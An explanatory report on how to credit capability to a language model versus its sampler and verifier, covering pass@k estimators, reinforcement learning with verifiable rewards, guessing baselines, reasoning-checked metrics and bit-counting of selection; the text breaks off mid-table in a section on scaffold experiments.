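# Crediting a capability to a language model alone or to the model with its sampler and verifier

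## The parts of the system and the claim in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Another program, the sampler, produces an answer by picking a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. Because the picks are random, the same model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and a few can be right when most are wrong. Researchers exploit this by drawing hundreds or thousands of answers and using a checker, called a verifier, to find a correct one. This can produce far higher scores than a single attempt, and there is disagreement about whether those scores measure the ability of the model alone or of the model with its sampler and verifier.

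Suppose a model attempts one competition problem 1,000 times and gets it right 3 times, and a grading script that has the correct answer finds those 3. Someone who reads only those 3 answers will think the model is a competent solver, even though a single attempt would almost certainly be wrong. Real cases are similar. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. One problem was to write a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters, and a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the tests with probability 0.005.

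### What each part does

Four parts produce the result in the example.

| Part | Receives | Returns | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The text so far | A probability for each possible next token | The same probabilities whenever the text is the same |
| Sampler | Those probabilities, plus its settings | Complete answers | 1,000 answers |
| Verifier | The problem and one candidate answer | Accept, reject or a score | 3 acceptances, 997 rejections |
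| Selection rule | The candidates and any verdicts on them | One answer to hand over | Any of the 3 |

Temperature, one of the sampler's settings, controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. Raising it makes the answers more varied. A top-p setting of 0.95 limits the sampler to the smallest set of tokens that holds 95 percent of the probability, which excludes the least likely ones. In this report, the sampler also includes the opening words of the prompt and the number of attempts.

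A verifier can be a set of unit tests, a proof checker, a second neural network or a person. The grading script in the example is an oracle verifier, meaning one that is always right. Some selection rules use no verifier at all. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, and in the example it would succeed only if no wrong answer appeared more than twice among the 997 wrong samples. Chen and colleagues compared two selection rules using 100 samples per problem from a further-trained Codex. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5 percent of the problems, while choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5 percent.

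### Pass@k

The usual score for repeated sampling is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem, let p be the probability that one sample is correct. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.003, this comes to 0.3 percent for one attempt, 26 percent for 100, 54 percent for 256 and 95 percent for 1,000. The model's weights are the same in every case. To score a whole benchmark, evaluators average this quantity over its problems.

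In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator has n samples, of which c were correct, and the obvious move is to put c/n in place of p. For k above 1 that gives an estimate that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and random error in c/n therefore inflates it. Chen and colleagues use an unbiased estimator instead:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of the possible batches of k samples from the n that contain no correct answer. If n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose 3 samples from the 10 and 56 ways to choose 3 from the 8 wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. For the 3-in-1,000 problem at k = 100, the two estimates are 27.1 and 26.0 percent, respectively.

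The estimator is unbiased, but it can still be imprecise. When k equals n, it is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky sample can change a problem's score from 0 to 1. If each sample has probability p = 0.001 of being correct, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 samples will contain no correct answer.

### Training against a verifier

The argument over what pass@k measures grew up around reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training method that *Tulu 3* (2024) named and defined. The model writes answers to problems whose solutions a program can check, and the verifier compares the final number with the key or runs unit tests. A correct answer gets a fixed reward and a wrong one gets nothing. An update rule then shifts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In a popular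 variant, GRPO, the model writes a small group of answers to each problem, and the update depends on how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If the whole group is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. When p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is 0.003, this happens to about 98 percent of groups of eight. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore complains that standard RLVR gets no signal from problems at the edge of a model's reach, where the model most needs new ways of reasoning.

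### The crossing curves

RLVR clearly raises single-attempt scores. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also gives a model reasoning abilities that the base model lacked. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. The main comparison used four base models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The paper compared each with a version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO on two collections of mathematics problems, rewarding only correctness. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23 and AIME24, which range from school word problems to a hard American competition.

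Yue and colleagues ran both sets of models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the benchmarks and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24. Both sets got the same prompt without worked examples. If anything, this put the base models at a disadvantage, because evaluators normally show base models a few examples, and without these they often produce badly formatted or senseless text.

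The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models passed them as k grew into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code generation and in mathematics problems with images, although those experiments usually started from an instruction-tuned model instead of a pure base model.

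They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. In a single run, 450 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on held-out competition problems from 10.2 to 28.3 percent but lowered pass@256 from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. But when they trained the same base model with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, all six versions had a higher pass@256 on MATH500 than the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Training can raise the average success rate at k = 1 but lower it at k = 256 if it makes moderately hard problems much easier and a few hard ones nearly impossible. A problem with p = 0.01 has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but if p falls to 0.0001, that chance is only 2.5 percent. At k = 1, this loss is less than one percentage point on one problem, and gains on other problems outweigh it. At k = 256, the base model would solve the easier problems anyway, so most of the remaining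 difference is the loss on the hard ones.

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k over practical selection methods because they wanted to find the limit of what the model can do, even if that limit might be of little use without an answer key. Majority voting, or having an imperfect verifier pick the best of N answers, can miss a correct answer that the model did produce. The question-and-answer page accompanying *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* states that one correct answer in k samples puts a problem within the model's potential scope. It also discusses another group's report of four AIME24 problems that the group's trained model solved with 64 samples and the base model did not. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the base model, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120.

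### The argument

Put as a chain of steps, the case against RLVR runs as follows.

1. If any of k samples is correct, the problem is within the model's ability.
2. At large k, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained model.
3. So training added no ability.

Yue and colleagues are more careful than this. They do not rule out a different result with larger models and more data. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve, so pass@k can detect a gain. But people usually repeat the simpler claim. NeurIPS (2025), the machine learning conference, made the paper a runner-up for its best paper award, and the selection committee took it to show that RLVR makes sampling more efficient without expanding the reasoning capacity that base models already have.

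The conclusion doesn't quite follow as written, because a base model could solve more problems in total while the trained model solved some that the base model never did. It follows only if the problems the trained model solves are a subset of those the base model solves, and Yue and colleagues have evidence that they nearly are. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also list the solved problems for part of a coding benchmark, where the trained model solved 20 problems and the starting model solved all but one of those.

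Later work has weakened the case for premise 2, that the base model does at least as well at large k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-tested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models on 1,000 problems. All four curves visibly crossed those of the base models, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter pair passed a statistical test that requires both an early gain and a later loss, and it passed narrowly, without any correction for multiple tests. The 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 2 points at k = 128. Yang used different problems and about half the token limit, so these results don't overturn the 9-point lead on Minerva, but that lead is a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

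The token limit itself matters a good deal, because base models tend to write longer answers and a grader marks an answer wrong if the limit cuts it off. On the same problems, Yang found no crossing for one trained model at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. So real crossings do occur. In Yang's own training runs, four GRPO versions of a small Qwen model fell behind their base near k = 200 and were still behind by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000 at k = 4,096.

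Training can also make a model start solving some problems and stop solving others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), 70 of the 265 problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable partway through training. Many of these had only one correct sample and may be noise, but some had several. The model also stopped solving 32 problems that the base model had solved at least five times, so not all of its losses were noise.

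Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a theoretical reason to expect crossings. Liu represents a model as a mixture of solution strategies, and training as a shift of probability among them. If every strategy is the only one that works on some set of problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success overall, the base model must have the higher pass@k once k is large enough. The theorem explains well why a crossing can happen. It is weaker support for the conclusion that training adds nothing, because Liu assumes that each strategy's success rate on each problem is fixed, which excludes training that makes a strategy work better.

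Premise 2 holds for some models and benchmarks but not others, and more experiments can settle which. Premise 1 is a different kind of claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. It is also widely used. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning and search advertising, describes pass@k as the widely adopted measure of a model's reasoning boundary.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show, perhaps unintentionally, how much depends on it. They too define ability by whether sampling solves the problem, and they conclude that RLVR creates new abilities. They place a problem outside a model's ability when p is below about 0.023, roughly the highest value still compatible with 128 straight failures, and inside it when p is at least 0.125. In their five-step example, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.3 solves the whole problem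 with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.0024. Training that raises the probability for each step to 0.7 raises the probability for the whole problem to about 0.168, which moves the problem from outside the model's ability to inside it.

By the pass@k formula, a success probability of 0.0024 per sample gives the untrained model a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 samples, the number Yue and colleagues drew on AIME24. The model therefore had the ability all along under premise 1, but not under the thresholds of Wang and colleagues. The two verdicts assume the same probability of success and differ on how rare a success can be and still count as the model's own. Drawing more samples would measure that probability more exactly but would not resolve the disagreement.

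A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, which is why Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct answer. The 3 good answers in 1,000 are useful only to someone who can find them, so part of the credit may belong to the verifier. Outside a benchmark, the verifier has no answer key and makes mistakes. Perhaps the model could do the checking itself. A better sampler might also get the correct answers from the same weights without a verifier, which would strengthen the case that the model had the ability. What counts as "the model" is also a choice. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a base model with 64 attempts per question solved 6 percent of a set of comparison questions when it had to answer directly, and 84 percent when it could have one round of interaction with its tools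 first.

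## Correct answers reached by chance

Under the argument's first premise, a problem is within a model's ability if any of k samples is correct. Without a limit on k, this credits the model with every problem for which p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is above zero. However small p is, (1 − p)^k shrinks toward zero as k grows, so pass@k tends to 1. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that in the limit, the score over a set of problems is just the share with p above zero.

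Almost any source of text has p above zero. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, so it has some chance of writing any given solution, unless a setting such as top-p removes the unlikely tokens. A program that picks tokens uniformly at random also has some chance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 1,000-token solution about once in 10^5000 attempts. Nobody would say that this program can do mathematics, so the premise needs a limit on the number of attempts.

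Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their values of k are realistic. Their base models produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is a practical number to draw. This answers the objection about random text well, but it is less convincing against a likelier kind of luck, in which the model writes a plausible but wrong solution whose final number happens to match the answer key. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that such guessing becomes a bigger problem in mathematics as k increases.

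### How far guessing gets

Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right with probability 0.001. By the pass@k formula, random guessing has a 12 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. The chance is much higher when there are fewer possible answers.

| Possible answers | Example | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
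|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test | 25% | 99.99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 30 | A probability task with 30 different answers | 3.3% | 66% | 98.7% | about 100% |
| 1,000 | AIME | 0.1% | 3.2% | 12% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | Any answer of up to six digits | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The AIME24 results of Yue and colleagues look less impressive next to this baseline. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a uniform guesser would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19. The base model solved 23, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in ten. The base model's success on the problem that took it 5,120 samples is also weak evidence, because a guesser would have a 99.4 percent chance of solving any given problem within that many attempts.

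This doesn't mean that the models were guessing. A model that gives the same wrong answer 500 times has made only one distinct guess, so the uniform baseline probably overstates its chance of reaching the right answer by luck. But a model that can narrow the answer down, say to small even numbers, has better odds than 1 in 1,000 even if it can't solve the problem. A fairer baseline would count the distinct answers a model gives. If a model's 1,024 samples contain 200 different integers, they cover a fifth of the possible AIME answers.

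Differences in how much their answers vary could also explain part of the crossing between base and trained models. Yang examined problems that a base model solved occasionally and its trained version never did. On these, the trained model nearly always gave a clear answer but kept repeating the same wrong one, often the base model's most common error. Such a model is correct by chance less often than a base model with more varied errors. But luck can't explain all the losses that Yang found. On each of two AIME24 problems, the starting model was right in 14 of 128 attempts, about 100 times the rate of uniform guessing. After training, the model was right in 105 of 128 attempts on one problem and in none on the other.

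The number of correct samples helps to distinguish luck from ability. If 3 of 1,000 samples are correct on a problem whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999, as on the AIME, guessing is still a possible explanation, because a uniform guesser gets 3 or more correct 8 percent of the time. It gets 10 or more correct only about once in nine million sets of 1,000 samples.

Researchers have begun to allow for guessing, though not consistently. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a self-training method, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison because repeated guesses over a few options inflate the score. It includes AIME up to k = 128, where random guessing would already score 12 percent. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, stop at k = 32, on the grounds that larger values give flawed reasoning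 more chances to reach the right answer by luck. That limit is sensible for AIME, but their benchmarks also include GPQA-Diamond, and in its usual four-option form random guessing would score 99.99 percent at k = 32.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric in which guessing is a moderate problem if it yields a pass rate of 10 percent or more. By that standard, guessing on AIME isn't a moderate problem at one attempt but becomes one at 106, so a benchmark's designers can't tell whether guessing will be a problem without knowing how many samples people will draw.

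A model's own outputs are of limited help in removing lucky answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly. Under this assumption, a model that scores 70 percent on a four-option test knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the other 40 percent, getting a quarter of those right. One in seven of its correct answers is then a lucky guess, and nothing in its output distinguishes lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Any measure of confidence based on that output can therefore rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one at most 93 percent of the time. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark that the paper tested, agreement among a model's samples stayed within the ceiling calculated this way. To do better, an evaluator has to require repeated success or examine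 the reasoning.

### Requiring repeated success

Repeating a question is a very effective way to detect blind guessing. On a question with five options, a random guesser has an 89 percent chance of being right at least once in ten trials, but only a 0.6 percent chance of being right six or more times. The chance of being right all ten times is about one in ten million, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025).

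Dragoi and colleagues apply the same idea to the dispute over RLVR. Their example of the problem with pass@k comes from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. The test set for one of its probability tasks has only 30 different answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1. Someone guessing from those 30 values would almost certainly do the same with far fewer attempts, so the perfect score is not evidence of reasoning.

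Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the model's success probability p is at least τ:

G(τ) = (number of problems with p ≥ τ) / (number of problems)

Suppose each sample from model A has a 0.5 chance of being correct on every problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. As k grows, A's pass@k approaches 1 and B's stays at 0.5, which makes A look better. Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ, shows the trade-off. A's Cover@τ is 1 for τ up to 0.5 and 0 above that, while B's is 0.5 at every τ above zero.

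Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem, the function 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero at p = 0 and has slope k(1 − p)^(k−1). It therefore equals the integral of that slope from 0 to p:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

Each threshold τ contributes to this integral only if p is at least τ. When we average over problems, the contribution at each τ is therefore multiplied by the share of problems that meet the threshold, which is G(τ):

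pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1 and form a Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts toward thresholds near zero, so a large-k score depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds at all. At k = 128, 95 percent of the weight lies on thresholds below 2.3 percent, and at k = 1,024, on thresholds below 0.3 percent.

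The pass@k values at all k together determine how p varies across problems, so a complete pass@k curve contains the same information as Cover@τ, but Cover@τ makes that variation easier to see.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of OMEGA problem, then tested it on problems that differed systematically from the training ones. Their "base" is this instruction-tuned model before the extra training. KL-Cov is meant to keep a model's answers varied, and GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward for correct answers that the model rarely produces. Scores are percentages averaged over the five kinds of problem.

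| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.34 | 14.94 | 1.10 |
| GRPO | 17.86 | 22.66 | 11.98 |
| GSPO | 18.00 | 20.26 | 15.36 |
| PPO | 18.38 | 22.66 | 13.68 |
| KL-Cov | 28.34 | 33.58 | 23.34 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.02 | 20.94 | 11.94 |

The base model solved about 15 percent of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only about 1 percent reliably. The trained models kept at least half of their coverage at the higher threshold. But training did not always help. On a separate task, finding integrals, the base model scored 55.67 at τ = 0.2 and 39.67 at τ = 0.8, and GRPO-Unlikeliness scored lower at both thresholds.

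These results show that training made the models more reliable on unfamiliar problems, which Yue and colleagues could accept. On the probability task with unfamiliar problems, the base model still did very well at thresholds below 0.01, as it did on pass@k at large k, and it lost its lead only at higher thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 excludes guessing, but it also excludes rare successes that aren't guesses. Codex had a 0.005 probability of writing its program to undo a letter scrambling, far too low to pass Cover@0.2, yet nobody writes such a program by luck. Conversely, a model that reliably reaches the right answer by a bad argument passes at any threshold. Dragoi and colleagues note that their metric doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

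### Requiring valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning directly. Its metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. The formula is the usual pass@k estimator, except that c, the number of correct samples, includes only those that pass both checks.

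Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it using RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one three times. They calculated the score under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

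By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report another exception in the conference version of the paper. When the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, RLVR produced no clear gap on AIME at large K, even by CoT-Pass@K.

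In one of their examples, a wrong argument reaches the right answer. The problem colors each corner of an octagon red or blue at random and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. Of the 256 colorings, 115 qualify. The base model's counts for two, three and four blue corners were 20, 40 and 46, while the correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. The errors cancel, so the total and the final answer are right. This may be luck, or the model may have learned the answer in pretraining, since the competition was public before the model's release. CoT-Pass@K does not count the solution as correct in either case, so the gap between it and pass@k includes memorized answers as well as lucky ones.

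The metric also adds a second verifier, a judge that can make mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution. Wrong rejections hurt a model more when it has few valid solutions. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a valid solution 20 percent of the time, independently on each reading. If all three verdicts must be positive, a valid solution fails 49 percent of the time. A base model with one valid solution among 1,024 samples then loses credit for the problem about half the time, while a trained model with 100 valid solutions almost never does.

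Wrongful approvals can help the base model instead. If the judge approves a flawed solution 10 percent of the time, and the base model has 20 flawed solutions with the right answer, a judge that reads each one once has an 88 percent chance of approving at least one. Requiring three approvals of the same solution cuts that chance to 2 percent if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that misses a subtle mistake once is likely to miss it again.

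Wen and colleagues read solutions by hand for problems with a few correct answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the judge's rejections. Wrongful rejections therefore probably don't explain the whole gap on AIME. The check can't reveal wrongful approvals, because the judge approved none of the reasoning in those cases.

Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding only correct answers improves reasoning in a simplified version of GRPO, provided that valid reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose valid reasoning is right 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 5 percent, and that 10 percent of the samples reason validly. The average reward is 0.135. Valid samples average 0.765 above that and flawed ones 0.085 below it, so the update favors valid reasoning.

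A flawed solution with the right answer still earns the full reward, and training doesn't eliminate such solutions. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned within 400 steps to answer many of the training questions correctly almost every time. For the median question in this group, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30 percent of the correct answers.

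### Reading the solutions by hand

Yue and colleagues also checked reasoning by hand, and their results favor the base model. For each model, they took the hardest problems it had solved, where fewer than 5 percent of its samples were correct, and looked for at least one valid chain of thought among the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 problems | 23 of 25 |
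| AIME24, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME24, Yue and colleagues first tried to remove problems that were easy to guess. They had the base model answer many times without reasoning, and dropped any problem the model got right occasionally but less than about 5 percent of the time. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 of 30 problems looked similar to the original ones. The base model solved seven hard problems from this set, but they excluded one because its solution skipped steps and they could not tell whether it was valid.

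A single valid solution proves that a model can produce one, so these checks establish that some of the base model's rare successes were more than lucky guesses. They are much weaker evidence of how many were. If the six AIME24 problems were a random sample, 5 out of 6 would be compatible with a true share from 36 percent to almost 100 percent. The GSM8K range is narrower, from 80 percent to almost 100 percent, but GSM8K consists of school word problems, and a high share there doesn't imply a high share on AIME.

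The hand check also doesn't cover the 12 problems that the filter removed, which include the ones where a lucky answer is most likely. The comparison of 23 solved problems with 19 includes all 30 problems, and a few lucky answers could account for the difference.

People can also disagree about which solutions are valid. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution to an AIME24 problem as an example of correct reasoning. One step requires adding 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 2,024, then subtracting 905. The model uses 1,924 and 805 instead. Both numbers are too low by 100, so the difference is still 1,119 and the final answer, 73, is correct. Someone who wants to know whether the model can find the right method might accept this solution, because the method is right. The judge in CoT-Pass@K, which is instructed to look for calculation errors even when the final answer is correct, should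 reject it. The two papers may disagree partly because they apply different standards.

### Passing many tests by luck

Programming problems are much less likely to be solved by chance, because a program has to produce the right output for many inputs. If a wrong program passed each test with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it would pass ten tests about once in 1,000 attempts, the same odds as guessing an AIME answer, and 20 tests about once in a million. Real tests aren't independent, and some are too weak to catch a wrong program, but blind guessing is rarely a serious concern. Yue et al. and Wen et al. both treat pass@k as reliable for code.

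Yue and colleagues also found the crossing in code, where it should disappear if lucky guesses caused it in mathematics. But Wen and colleagues tested other models and found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained with RLVR, stayed ahead of its starting model with up to 1,024 samples on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead of its starting model on the newest version they tested, though at large K the two differed only on the medium and hard problems.

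Guessing can't explain why the pass@k curves cross on code for some pairs of models but not for others. Differences in training method, starting model and problem difficulty are more likely causes. Lucky answers probably inflate the base models' scores on short-answer mathematics at large k, but removing them would not settle whether training adds ability.

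## Measuring how much the verifier contributes

On the 3-in-1,000 problem, 1,000 attempts and an oracle verifier raise the success rate from 0.3 to 95 percent. We can measure the verifier's contribution by counting how much information its selection adds, by swapping models and the software around them to see how scores change, or by dividing the joint score with a formula from game theory. These methods can give very different answers for the same system.

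### Counting the bits that selection adds

Suppose a model gives each possible answer y with probability P(y), and its correct answers have a total probability of p. If we keep sampling until an oracle verifier accepts something, every wrong answer ends up with probability zero and every correct one with probability Q(y) = P(y)/p. The usual measure of how far Q has moved from P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log₂(Q(y)/P(y)) over answers drawn from Q. That ratio is 1/p for every correct answer, so

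KL(Q‖P) = log₂(1/p) = −log₂ p bits

One bit is the narrowing from two equally likely options to one. Selection adds 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 8.4 bits when p = 0.003, and each halving of p adds another bit. The verifier does not change the relative odds of the correct answers, so if the model writes one correct proof ten times as often as another, the first is still ten times as common after filtering.

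With a limited number of attempts, some runs contain no correct answer, so the narrowing is smaller. For p = 0.003 and 1,000 attempts, it is 7.7 bits if the system returns a wrong answer when no attempt is correct.

There is also a bound that depends only on the number of samples, n. Suppose a scorer ranks n samples without ties and the system keeps the best one. Let u be the probability that a fresh sample from the model would score no higher than the one kept. For a single random sample, u is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 if no single answer is very likely. The best of n has density nu^(n−1) instead. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

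∫₀¹ nu^(n−1) ln(nu^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

A nat is about 1.44 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 is the better answer. Selection can add at most 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the model's answers are so varied that the n samples are unlikely to include a repeat, and the scorer can rank them all. A verifier that only accepts or rejects can't add more than −log₂ p bits, however many samples it checks.

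For 1,024 samples the bound is 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. A million samples would raise it only to 18.5 bits.

### How much of the answer that is

With 1,000 possibilities, an AIME answer holds about 10 bits. Pointing to one of 1,024 samples also takes 10 bits, so selection could supply the entire answer. This is what happens when a uniform guesser succeeds, because the guesser has no information about the problem. (The average narrowing over all of its runs, including the failures, is 5.4 bits, which is within the bound.)

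A 300-token program, by contrast, holds about 5,000 bits, since each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17. Not all of these bits have to be right, because many different programs can do the same job. But even if 10^300 of the possible texts were correct, choosing tokens at random would produce one of them with probability 10^−1200, so the model and the selection among its samples would still have to supply about 4,000 bits. Selecting among 1,024 samples adds at most 8.6 bits on average, so nearly all of the 4,000 come from the model.

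The weakness of this argument is that bits measure how far the possible texts have been narrowed down, not how hard it was to narrow them. Most of the 4,000 bits go into making the text a valid program, with correct keywords, matching brackets and defined variables. A model that writes fluent but useless code supplies nearly all of them. Choosing the right one of two plausible algorithms adds only one bit, even if it is the hardest part of the problem. Looking answers up in a key and having an expert check them for a month also add the same number of bits if both methods accept the same answers.

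A weaker language model is often a better baseline than random text. If the weaker model solves the problem with probability p₀ and the model we are assessing does so with probability p, the total narrowing splits neatly:

log₂(1/p₀) = log₂(p/p₀) + log₂(1/p)

The first term on the right is what the better model adds, and the second is what selection adds. The table applies the equation to a programming problem with p = 0.003. The weaker models are hypothetical.

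| Baseline | p₀ | Bits from the model | Bits from selection | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10^−1200 | 3,978 | 8.4 | 99.8% |
| Much weaker language model | 0.000001 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 58% |
| Weaker language model | 0.0001 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 37% |
| Slightly weaker language model | 0.001 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 16% |

Selection adds 8.4 bits in every row, yet the model's share falls from nearly all of the total to about a sixth. Random text is a sensible baseline for testing whether a model can program at all, but last year's model is a more sensible one for testing what the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

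The same arithmetic applies to the dispute over RLVR. If training raises p from 0.003 to 0.5, selection has to add only 1 bit instead of 8.4, because the weights now supply the other 7.4. A verifier supplied those 7.4 bits during training, but the trained model no longer needs it for them. Under the argument's first premise, a problem is within a model's ability if at least one of k samples is correct, so the models before and after training get the same credit at k = 1,024 despite this difference.

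### Swapping models and scaffolds

Counting bits works well when the system draws complete answers and filters them, but many current systems are more complicated. An AI agent works in steps, calling tools and reading the results, inside software called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold sets the prompts, tools, memory and retries, and may include a verifier. Researchers can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's with a factorial design, running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks.

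*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, divides the variation in such an experiment into four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + rerun noise

The model effect is a model's average score across scaffolds minus the overall mean, and the scaffold effect is a scaffold's average across models minus the same mean. The interaction is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. It is zero if every model gains equally from a better scaffold. Squaring each term and adding up the squares gives its share of the variation. The paper's "harness share" includes the interaction, which is reasonable for someone choosing a harness, but the interaction depends just as much on the model.

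Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a preregistered experiment of this kind. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question. The baseline scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action. In planner-actor-rater, the same model plays all three roles, and the rater reviews the answer and sends it back if necessary. Planner-then-executor writes a plan and then follows it, with no rater.

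The table gives percent accuracy on the harder questions. It excludes attempts ended by a software fault in handling web pages, which affected only the Anthropic models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
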